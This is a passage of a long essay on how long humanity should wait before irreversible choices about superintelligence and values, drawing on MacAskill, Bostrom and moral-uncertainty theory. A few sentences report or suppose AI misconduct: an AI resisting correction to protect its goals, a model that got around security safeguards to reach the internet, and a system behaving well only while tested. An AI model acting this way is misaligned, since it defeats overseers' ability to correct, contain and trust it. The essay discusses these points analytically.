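The slow version may also be unnecessary. *steven0461's Shortform Feed* suggests that protecting people's reflection from bad influences, without shutting out good ones, would take a very deep understanding of human values. Any intelligence with that understanding could take many shortcuts to the answer instead of making people live through the whole process. But MacAskill, in another interview that MichaelA quotes, says it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then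 do it. He would prefer AI to supply arguments while people make the judgments, perhaps gradually handing more of those judgments over to AI.

### A month at a time

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes starting with a pause short enough to arrange without a world government. When AI progress begins to accelerate sharply, the leading country could stop frontier development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they need another month, and later perhaps several more. They would make each decision with new information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

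He applies the same idea to values. Once somebody has built human-level AI that does what its developers intend, the leading country could invite representatives of every nation to a one-month constitutional convention. They would decide questions like who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month wasn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The whole process might take a few months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

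MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) proposes that a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, announce when the critical period has begun. The United States would have promised beforehand to pause for a month at that point. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though MacAskill expects the United States would still have the final say. The plan assumes an American lead of more than a month, and it may fail if the lead is shorter or if progress is so fast that a month is too long.

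The proposal is far more practical than ten thousand years of debate, but it depends on the same process as the "lock-in escape velocity" that MacAskill warns about, in which a government uses each period of security to win a longer one. A commenter, Jacob Watts, pointed out that adopting a constitution for a month, then one for a year, then a longer one could be a gradual slide into lock-in. But he added that people who deliberate may change their minds about whether to go on, unlike a ruler who always wants to keep power.

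Whether an arrangement becomes permanent depends on how its chance of ending changes over time. If a one-month pause has a 90 percent chance of renewal every month, it will last ten months on average. Its chance of lasting more than five years is only about 1 in 550, so permanence isn't a serious danger in that case.

Suppose a government's first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 20 percent chance of losing power in each term. It will fall eventually, though it has an 11 percent chance of lasting ten terms, or more than ten thousand years. If it uses each term to halve the chance of losing power in the next, it has a 65 percent chance of never falling. The same arithmetic applies to existential risk, where humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling.

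MacAskill's convention would be safe from this as long as the people who ran it didn't gain power over the next renewal. A month is probably too short for them to gain much. A temporary world constitution with its own courts, inspectors and robots could be riskier, because whoever controlled these would be in a much better position at the end of the year than at the beginning.

Another commenter, OscarD, worried that if supporters of the short pause say openly that one month might turn into many years, people who want faster progress will treat it as a slippery slope and oppose even the month. OscarD didn't think supporters should hide this possibility. A firm promise to end the pause after a month would reassure opponents, but it would also remove the option to extend it, which is most of what MacAskill wants from the pause.

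### How to make a pause end

An expiry date does little to stop a waiting period from becoming permanent if renewal is easy. In 1842, Britain's Parliament approved an income tax for three years. The tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament always does. Politicians can also use an expiry date to win over doubters by promising a careful review that never takes place. Clear criteria for ending the waiting period and a well-funded reviewer would help, but nobody yet knows what criteria would show that moral philosophy is finished. One suggestion is to keep waiting for as long as people are still changing their minds. But people also stop changing their minds when they no longer hear anything new, so a stagnant society would pass this test too.

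It matters more which side has to win the vote. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s and to reconsider by 1990 at the latest. But setting new catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, so a little over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep the suspension going, and it was still in force more than thirty years later. This is Hanson's veto on a small scale. Many people who think whaling is wrong are glad of the result, but countries that had agreed only to a pause got something close to a ban. Norway resumed commercial whaling under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

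A pause in genetic research went much more as planned. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They also called for an international meeting on the dangers, which took place at Asilomar in California the following February. The participants decided that most of the work could go ahead with precautions, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The pause covered a narrow range of experiments, and the people who decided when to end it were mostly scientists who wanted to resume their research.

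These cases suggest that a pause is more likely to end if the people it burdens decide whether to renew it. Most members of the whaling commission had no whalers to answer to. But giving those people control can also end a pause too soon. AI companies would have an even stronger reason than the biologists to declare the danger over, so leaving the decision to them would be unwise. If the pause ended unless a simple majority of governments voted to continue it, a small group would at least be unable to prolong it.

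An authority that enforced one narrow rule would also find it harder to make itself permanent than one that ran the whole economy. MacAskill's ban on settling other star systems before 2100, for example, would need inspectors to watch for launches, but it wouldn't need anyone to supervise what people read or how they raise their children.

An expiry date will work only if people can tolerate what happens when it passes. If the end of a ban on space settlement means a race in which the strongest country takes everything, nearly every other country will vote to renew the ban, even if they are tired of it. The founders could prevent this by agreeing on a default for what happens when the ban ends. In one of MichaelA's quotations, MacAskill considers giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. By Ord's count of the galaxies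 within reach, each person would get about two. MacAskill thought the outcome would be pretty good, though maybe not the best possible. Most people might accept this over a race, but those who think nobody should settle the galaxies would still have a reason to vote for another year of reflection.

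## Can death and suffering be reduced before anything irreversible is chosen?

Humanity could spend another year reflecting on what to do with the galaxies without delaying a cure for cancer. Delaying lock-in postpones only the benefits that require it, so the loss depends on how many benefits do. The main ones to consider are medicine, poverty relief, the reform of animal farming and the use of space. Pursuing any of these might also lock in some choices.

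### Relief without lock-in

Bostrom's timing rule for people who care only about their own lifespans can show how much it would matter if cures did not have to wait for the choice of values. Suppose a century of reflection would halve the chance of a fatal mistake. If medicine had to wait for the choice, such people would choose at once if the chance of a fatal mistake was below 76 percent. If ordinary research cut their yearly chance of dying from 2.5 to 0.5 percent while the choice stayed open, they would choose at once only if the chance of a fatal mistake was below 36 percent. If research cut their yearly chance of dying to 0.2 percent, the limit would be 14 percent.

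Many cures need no agreement about values. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Many cures may not need superintelligence either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he also calls for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further and argues that humanity should build other kinds of AI instead of AGI or superintelligence. Amodei sells AI and may be too optimistic about what it can cure. But if his forecast is roughly right, much of the medicine could arrive even if AI improved more slowly.

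Life extension is riskier than other medicine, because the death of old people is one of the ways a society's values change. If everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and the population stayed the same size, 93 percent of the people alive at the end of a century of reflection would have been alive at the start. People who live for centuries can still change their minds, so this isn't lock-in. But a society that expects to cure ageing before it chooses its values would be wise to adopt term limits for its rulers first.

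Ending extreme poverty would commit humanity to less. Giving an extra $3 a day to each of the 811 million people who live on less than that would cost about $890 billion a year, under 1 percent of world output. But if AI takes over most work, and one company or government pays everybody an income from the proceeds, people who depend on that income will find it hard to oppose whoever pays it, so shares that people own outright would be safer.

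The economists' argument about the forest and the road supports closing factory farms now, rather than waiting until people have thought more about the moral question. Later generations can rebuild the farms if they conclude that chickens don't matter, but if they conclude that chickens do matter, they can do nothing for the ones already dead. In the meantime, people who enjoy meat would lose something, unless they were happy with meat grown from cells. Genetic changes meant to help wild animals are different, because they may be impossible to reverse once they have spread through a wild population. Trials on small islands or in enclosures would be easier to contain.

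Limited use of space could also provide a great deal. Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the sun's light, so a society that used a millionth of the sun's output would have over 2,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could build factories and settlements around the solar system and leave every other star unclaimed. The limit would also slow down anyone who tried to break the agreement by saving up energy to send probes to other stars. MacAskill thought an hour of the sun's full output might power probes to the whole galaxy. Saving that much at a millionth of the sun's output would take 114 years, although saving five minutes' worth would take less than ten.

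Sending one probe to one star would take far less energy, so inspectors would still have to watch for launches. One country might also take the whole millionth and use it to dominate the others. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it leaves unclear who owns what a company mines there. Expiring leases would keep that question open better than permanent titles would.

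### When the benefits need superintelligence

Other benefits, perhaps including a full cure for ageing, may require superintelligence. If deploying it also irreversibly settled which values shape the future, delaying that choice would delay these benefits too, and the deaths and suffering they could prevent would continue in the meantime.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose definition of lock-in MacAskill uses, explain why a constitution enforced by AGI could last so long. A computer can store a very detailed description of a set of values and correct any copying errors. An AGI with those values could then act on them for as long as someone, or something, maintained the hardware. If most of the world's economic and military power supported such an institution, they think it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

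Their argument assumes that developers can make an AGI pursue the goals they intend. If they fail, a powerful AGI might lock in goals that nobody chose.

The argument applies to almost any instructions, including instructions to keep a question open. For example, a superintelligence might be instructed to cure diseases, stop anyone from seizing power, and accept any new long-term goals that two-thirds of humanity approve. Deploying it would settle the two-thirds rule but leave the long-term goals undecided.

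One difficulty is that an AI with a long-term goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, since it would then be less likely to achieve the original one. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it still lets people correct it or switch it off. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a system much more intelligent than its overseers, and current systems sometimes evade much simpler restrictions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

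Another problem is that a perfectly corrigible AI obeys whoever controls it. If one government controls it, that government decides how open the future remains. The voters in the amendment procedure would need a way to check that the AI was counting their votes.

A narrower deployment would avoid some of this. A superintelligence confined to a laboratory could design drugs for people to test and manufacture, with no authority over armies or courts. Society would lose any benefits that depend on a machine acting in the world on its own, but it might still get most of the medicine. The people running the laboratory would still have far better advice than anyone else, so the laboratory would need outside inspectors.

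### Build quickly, then pause

If reducing death and suffering requires superintelligence, the best time to wait may be after somebody has built it and before anyone uses it widely. Bostrom divides the delay into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so safety researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. In the second, developers have built the system but hold it back. They can study it directly and use it to help with the research, so safety should improve much faster at first, then more slowly as they run out of easy problems.

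In one scenario, AGI is available immediately. Safety research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If an immediate launch would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting 3.6 months lowers the chance to 35 percent, and waiting 1.3 years lowers it to 26 percent. Another five years of work lowers it only to 20 percent.

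Bostrom calculates the best pause for people who discount the future at 3 percent a year, expect life to become twice as good, and value each extra year a little less than the last. They should launch at once if the risk starts at 1 percent, wait 3.6 months if it starts at 5 percent, and wait 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent. At 80 percent or more, they should wait 6.3 years. The same waits recur because they end when progress slows down.

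If AGI is still 20 years away and research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, a 50 percent risk will have fallen to about 6 percent by the time anyone can build the system. The best pause before launch is then only 3.6 months. But someone who could build AGI immediately would do better, in this model, to build it, pause for 4.1 years and launch almost 16 years early. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

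The faster plan launches at a risk of about 19 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the slower plan, which takes 16 years longer. People who care only about those now alive may accept the higher risk, since many people alive today would die during those extra years. To anyone who cares about humanity's survival, the faster plan looks like a terrible choice.

The plan also requires the first developer to hold back a finished system for years, although competitors may be only a few months behind. Even a lead of 3.6 months would allow time for the most productive stage, which removes about 30 percent of the risk. The 30 percent figure is an assumption, since nobody has had a superintelligence to study.

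Something similar might be true of values. People may learn most about which future to choose once they can see what the technology makes possible and ask it for advice, but they would also be more tempted to use it.

### Waiting for a test result

A fixed launch date is a poor plan if researchers can learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore adds tests to the model. He assumes that when AGI first becomes possible, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals its risk at that moment.

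If AGI is available immediately, the average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test, after about two months. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The developers now choose a policy for whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results, rather than setting a date in advance.

Testing can shorten or lengthen the wait before launch. If the third stage of safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years. Bostrom finds that with tests, the average wait falls to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. If that stage reduces the risk by only 5 percent a year, tests increase the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. On this slower schedule, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system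 that began at 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that began at 99 percent.

These gains are modest, which Bostrom attributes partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The model may still overstate how much tests help, because a dangerous system that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. Tests also help only if the people in charge change their plans in response to the results.

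There is no comparable test for values. The nearest substitute might be to let several groups reflect separately and then compare their conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that the answer didn't depend on which arguments each group heard first, while disagreement would give society a reason to keep the choice open.

### Cures first

The main reason to hurry in Bostrom's model is the ordinary death rate, so the best pause is longer if cures arrive before the launch. The table assumes that AGI is available immediately and that the third stage of research reduces risk by 5 percent a year. The yearly chance of dying starts at 1 in 40 and may change as soon as AGI becomes possible. The discount rate is 3 percent except in the last column.

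| Risk at the start | Death rate doubles to 1 in 20 | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, discount rate of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 5 years | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

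In the last two columns, a launch can't make anybody live longer, because the death rate is already as low as superintelligence would make it. It can only make life better, so how long people wait depends mostly on how impatient they are for that improvement. With no discounting and no assumption that extra years are worth less and less, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 130 years when the risk starts at 50 percent. Even people who care only about their own lives could then accept more than a century of reflection.

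People might be willing to wait even before the cures arrive. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because the risk of dying in that time would be lower than the risk of dying in ten years at present death rates.

Bostrom thinks a breakthrough in slowing ageing without superintelligence is more plausible if AGI takes several decades to arrive, but he gives no probability for it. This is a serious gap, because the short waits in most of the paper's tables are based on the assumption that no such breakthrough will happen. Someone who thought there was a good chance of one should want to wait longer than those tables suggest.

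### Calendar time and thinking time

Even with cures, ten thousand years is a long time to wait while people reflect. But the benefit of reflection depends on how much thinking gets done, not how long it takes, and AI might fit much more thinking into a year. That is why MacAskill thought a constitutional convention might take either months or thousands of years, depending on whether people were willing to defer to AI advisers. He adds that people who reflect even a little may realise how much more reflection they need.

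In the earlier example, reflection gradually raises society's chance of choosing well from 50 to 90 percent. The table shows how long it is best to wait if AI speeds up this learning.

| Speed of learning | Best wait at a hazard of 0.1% a year | Chance of surviving and choosing well | Best wait at a hazard of 1% a year | Chance of surviving and choosing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 112 years | 77% | 14 years | 52% |
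| 10 times faster | 22 years | 88% | 11 years | 77% |
| 100 times faster | 3.4 years | 90% | 2.2 years | 88% |

Faster thinking helps most when the world is dangerous. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, people who insist on doing all the thinking themselves are 25 percentage points less likely to succeed than people who learn ten times faster. When the hazard is low, their chance of success falls by less, but they wait 90 years longer, which matters a lot if any cures have to wait too.

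Some parts of reflection may be impossible to speed up. People need time to read, argue, get used to an unwelcome conclusion, and try out new ways of living. Suppose 1 percent of a 10,000-year reflection has to happen at human speed, and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. The whole process would still take about 110 years, 100 of them for the human part.

Moral reasoning is also harder to check than mathematics. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, AI has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it. Nobody can do the same to confirm that an AI has found the right view about the suffering of insects, and if every society relied on similar advisers, they might all make the same mistake.

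How much this matters depends partly on what values are. If there are moral truths, an answer is no less correct because a machine found it, and people who refuse its help give up a lot for the satisfaction of working it out themselves. If Gloor is right that some people's values are under-defined, an adviser could determine which values they end up with by choosing which argument to present first. Such people must decide for themselves, but an AI could still save them centuries by finding the arguments and working out the consequences of each option.

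### Proposals from 2026

Recent proposals to slow down AI would mostly delay a technology, not a choice of values. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment, Landymore reports. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Lotz. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Those tools would make a delay possible without starting one. OpenAI's proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* comes closest to protecting a choice of values.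 It would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that humanity keeps control of its future. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, says the limits can rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to pause advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules, and to ban superintelligence outright. The pause would delay a technology, while the ban would last unless a later Congress repealed it. Their definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover the AGI that Bostrom wants developers to build quickly and then hold back.

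## How long should we wait if moral views disagree?

Someone who is sure of one moral view can use it to decide how long to wait, but most of us aren't sure and still have to act.

Suppose an official must decide whether a society makes its irreversible choice now, in 10 years or in 200 years, and nobody can have the new medicine or the relief from suffering until the society chooses. The official gives the total view a 40 percent chance of being right, a view that counts only people alive now 35 percent, and a view that puts present suffering first 25 percent. The scores below are invented, with 100 for the best option on each view and 0 for the worst.

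| Wait | Total view (40%) | Present-people view (35%) | Present-suffering view (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 years | 30 | 100 | 90 |
| 200 years | 100 | 0 | 0 |

### Follow the likeliest view, or average them?

The simplest method is to follow the most likely view, which here means waiting 200 years. The official never has to compare one view's scores with another's, but they would be choosing an option that they think is 60 percent likely to be the worst of the three.

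The answer also depends on how the official counts views. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone who is 90 percent sure of utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten varieties, and 10 percent sure of egoism. If they follow the likeliest view, they should act as an egoist. Similarly, if the official divides the 40 percent equally between two versions of the total view that both recommend 200 years, the present-people view becomes the likeliest, at 35 percent, and the recommended wait drops to 10 years.

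The official could instead treat moral doubt like doubt about the weather and average each option's scores, weighted by how likely each view is to be right. The ten-year wait then scores 0.4 × 30 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 90 = 69.5, compared with 46 for choosing at once and 40 for waiting 200 years, so ten years is best. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method in *Moral Uncertainty*.

But the calculation assumes that 100 points matter equally on every view. If the total view's points count a thousand times as much, because so many future lives are at stake on that view, the 200-year wait scores 40,000 and the ten-year wait about 12,058. Any factor above 2.05 is enough to change the answer. With a factor of a thousand, the official should wait 200 years even if they think the total view is only 0.14 percent likely to be right.

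### How big are the stakes on each view?

We can compare the stakes on two views by finding something they agree on. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, point out that the total view and the present-people view agree about the value of helping someone who already exists. If we use that as a common unit, the total view differs only in counting many more people. A factor of a thousand is then far too small to capture the difference in stakes. Bostrom estimated that 10²³ biological humans could live around the stars of our supercluster. If a longer wait made such a future more likely by one in a trillion, the expected gain would be 100 billion people, about twelve times as many as are alive today.

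Another way is to give every view an equal say by using the same range for each, as the table does. But then an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone suggests waiting 200 years while banning all new medicine and aid. This option scores 50 on the total view and −150 on each of the others. It is worse than a plain 200-year wait on every view, but it stretches the range of the two present-focused views from 100 points to 250. When the official rescales all three views to run from 0 to 100, the plain 200-year wait beats the ten-year wait by 76 to 71. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest ignoring such options when setting the scales, which would make ten years best again.

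Some philosophers think there is no fact about how stakes compare across views. If they are right, the official can't calculate an average. Greaves and Ord mention a less drastic possibility, that each person has to choose an exchange rate between views but many rates are reasonable. Two officials with the same moral doubts could then reasonably recommend waits of 10 and 200 years.

### Should the view with the largest stakes win?

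Greaves and Ord show how far averaging can favour the total view. They consider an action that slightly improves the lives of people now but creates some chance of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the expected loss on the total view grows without limit, while the gain on the rival views they consider stays below a fixed amount. The total view therefore determines the choice when that population is large enough, however unlikely you think the view is, unless the exchange rate between the views also changes with the population.

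On a critical-level view, an extra person makes the world better only if their life is better than some fixed standard, so a huge future population would be a disaster if most lives were good but fell short of that standard. The stakes are also enormous on Vinding's view, which gives suffering equal weight whenever it occurs. Someone who gives weight to these views may be very unsure whether to settle space, and that uncertainty is a reason to think longer first.

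In everyday life we often let large stakes outweigh low probabilities. Greaves and Ord give the example of locking a bicycle outside the office even though the chance of theft on any one day is probably below 5 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is 60 percent sure that eating meat is fine and 40 percent sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. If this person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, avoiding it seems sensible.

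The same reasoning looks much worse when a tiny probability of huge stakes decides the choice, which philosophers call "fanaticism". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is almost certain that they should pay to save a child from malaria, but who has seen some evidence that another charity saves souls from hell. The donor has almost no faith in that charity's religion, but on its teachings a soul is worth astronomically more than a life, so averaging could favour paying to save souls instead.

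Avoiding fanaticism has its own problems. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless in this sense, too timid, or inconsistent in how it ranks options across different choices. A timid rule might reject a slightly lower chance of success however much larger the prize.

Giving the total view a lot of influence doesn't make the official in the example a fanatic, since 40 percent is not a tiny probability. But they should worry that the other 60 percent may stop mattering. If the stakes on the total view are large enough, no number of deaths among people alive today would change the recommendation.

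Even if a long wait would have the best results, we may not be obliged to accept it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the principle that when enough is at stake, we ought to do whatever is best. He uses a well-known example in which Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are. Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, letting the match continue would be the better outcome. If both judgments are right, we are not always obliged to bring about the best outcome, even when an enormous amount of value is at stake.

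This doesn't show that the dying always come first, because a good future is worth far more to each person in it than an hour of football. Mogensen himself says nobody should take seriously the view that we must save one identified patient instead of vaccinating an entire population, no matter how many lives the vaccine would save.

### What would a bargain look like?

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, though he said the metaphor was only roughly right. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small party has something to trade.

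The official's parliament has 40 delegates for the total view, 35 for present people and 25 for present suffering. If they all vote for their favourite option, there is a 40 percent chance of a 200-year wait, a 35 percent chance of a ten-year wait and a 25 percent chance of no wait. All three parties would do better if the 25 present-suffering delegates and seven of the total-view delegates agreed to vote for ten years instead. The lottery would then give a 67 percent chance of a ten-year wait and a 33 percent chance of a 200-year wait.

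| Agreement | Total view | Present-people view | Present-suffering view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50.5 | 50 | 56.5 |
| 67% chance of 10 years, 33% chance of 200 | 53.1 | 67 | 60.3 |
| Relief in 10 years, distant resources in 200 | 95 | 100 | 90 |

Newberry and Ord then choose the option with the most votes, a ten-year wait, to avoid leaving the outcome to chance. This works only because the delegates believe the lottery is real. The total-view delegates gave up seven votes to raise their expected score to 53.1, but they end up with a score of 30.

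Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible deal, it multiplies together the parties' gains compared with having no deal, then picks the deal with the largest product. In this example it also gives about a two-thirds chance of ten years. If the total view's scores were a thousand times larger, every product would be too, so the same deal would win. The official can therefore use this method without deciding how stakes compare across views.

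The last row of the table shows a much better deal, in which the society starts using the new medicine and relieving suffering after ten years but waits 200 years to decide who owns the galaxies. This becomes possible if the society can provide medicine and relief without first making that decision. I have to assume a score for the total view, and I chose 95 to allow for some added risk from using the technology early.

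Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the example of Jenny, who is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, to explain why such packages work. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing extinction. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, while the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If she takes the questions separately, the result under Nash's formula is a coin flip for each. If she takes them together, the result is to let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, so each view determines the choice that matters most under it.

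Similarly, the present-people delegates can give up an early claim to galaxies that their constituents may never reach, and the total-view delegates can give up a few of Earth's resources for medicine and relief. Averaging also favours this package on the original scales, where it scores 95.5. But if the total view's points count a thousand times as much, the five points lost on that view outweigh everything the living would gain, and averaging implies that the official should make everyone wait 200 years. Newberry and Ord likewise object that averaging tends to pick extremes over compromises.

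Money is easier to divide than time. Kaczmarek and colleagues think it is attractive to divide a budget in proportion to how likely you find each view, as long as the causes don't interfere with one another. The official could spend 40 percent on making the long-term future go well, 35 percent on medicine for people alive now and 25 percent on relieving suffering. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar proposal for a donor torn between global health and future generations.

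Dividing the wait in the same proportions would give about 84 years. By then, most people alive today would be dead, and society would have done less than half of the reflection. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. Using half the bricks on each shaft would kill all the animals.

Even money can be wasted if each moral view's share is spent undoing the other's work. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who funds both fertility treatment and contraception, which cancel out, when malaria nets would have been better according to both of the donor's moral views. A society that paid one group to campaign for an early launch and another to campaign against it would make the same mistake. Both groups might prefer to spend the money making the launch safer.

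### When does the bargain break down?

The package in the table is impossible if a single act settles both questions. Suppose a superintelligence would cure ageing but also fix the values that shape the future, and the only options are to launch it in 10 years or in 200. The delegates then have nothing to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that with only two options, Nash's formula often gives each one a chance equal to the credence behind it, which here would mean a 60 percent chance of launching in 10 years and a 40 percent chance of launching in 200.

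Few people would want to settle the future by lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about using one in a smaller case, where someone is 10 percent sure that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. One of them finds it plausible to push him with a probability of 10 percent, and another finds that wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option the lottery would be most likely to select. In the launch example, that means waiting ten years, with no concession to the total-view delegates.

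A bargain also depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If a rival is about to launch, failing to agree might mean not waiting at all. The present-suffering delegates would then score 100 without a deal, so they would reject every deal in the table. They would accept a long wait for distant resources only if relief came immediately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible starting points for the negotiation but find none clearly right. Bargaining avoids comparing stakes, but its result depends on which starting point is chosen.

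The deal also depends on later governments keeping it. The present-people side would receive its benefits after ten years, while the total-view side would have to trust those governments for another 190. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the options in a bargain should be the plans a person can decide on now. A society that can't bind its successors can't really decide on a 200-year wait, so by this test the deal may not be an option.

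Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of averaging, but in a later version of their paper they consider it neither clearly better nor clearly worse (quoted in Kaczmarek et al.). I think bargaining over the length of a delay is more useful for finding compromise packages than for choosing between two dates. If a plan achieves most of what matters on each view, the official has a good reason to choose it even without knowing which method is correct.

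### Who may impose the cost?

A law that delays a technology also binds people who don't share the official's moral doubts. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, examine how moral uncertainty affects the justification of coercive laws, and contrast their approach with finding the correct moral theory and applying it to politics. An official who is only 40 percent sure of the total view has especially little excuse for imposing it on everyone.

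People who die during the wait have the clearest complaint, because some of them would have lived if the technology had arrived sooner. A ban not only fails to help them but also stops willing doctors from treating willing patients. Waiting leaves society free to choose later, but for the people who die it is as irreversible as a bad choice of values would be.

It is less clear that people born after a hasty choice would have a valid complaint about it. Mogensen discusses a woman, Hiroko, who can either conceive a child now, who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a different child, who will be able to see. (He invites readers who don't think blindness makes a life worse to substitute another condition.) He thinks it would be better for her to wait, but that she may not be obliged to. She would be allowed to have the blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than the sighted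 one. It is then hard to explain why she would not be allowed to have the blind child rather than the sighted one.

A society that hurries is in a similar position, since who is born depends on when it chooses. If their lives are worth living, the hasty choice hasn't made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Mogensen adds that if Hiroko need not wait even when nobody else has a claim against waiting, people surely need not put the future first when somebody has such a claim.

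Many people think Hiroko ought to wait, and Mogensen claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. His argument doesn't justify creating lives so miserable that they aren't worth living, and it doesn't apply to people who are already alive. A launch that goes wrong next year may kill a child who would otherwise have lived to 80, and that child has as strong a complaint as a patient who dies waiting for a cure.

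This makes the first ten years of waiting easier to justify to the dying than the next 190. During the first ten, safety research protects other living people, who have the same kind of claim as the dying. After that, a growing share of the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet. The official can still think those later benefits matter more, but it would be hard to tell a dying patient that any particular person needs the delay as much as the patient needs the cure.

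A society that waits owes something to the people who lose by waiting. It could give dying patients early access to experimental drugs, since they have the least to lose if a drug fails. It could also move money from investments that will pay off after the wait to medicine and relief now. The people who benefit from a more careful choice would then inherit a little less, and so bear part of the cost of waiting.

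People alive now have a good claim to decide which medical risks to take with their own bodies, but a much weaker claim to decide forever who owns galaxies that most of them will never reach. A society can respect both points if it can make the two decisions separately. If building one machine would settle both, the living will have to decide for everyone, including the unborn, who can't vote, and the dying, who may not live to see the result.
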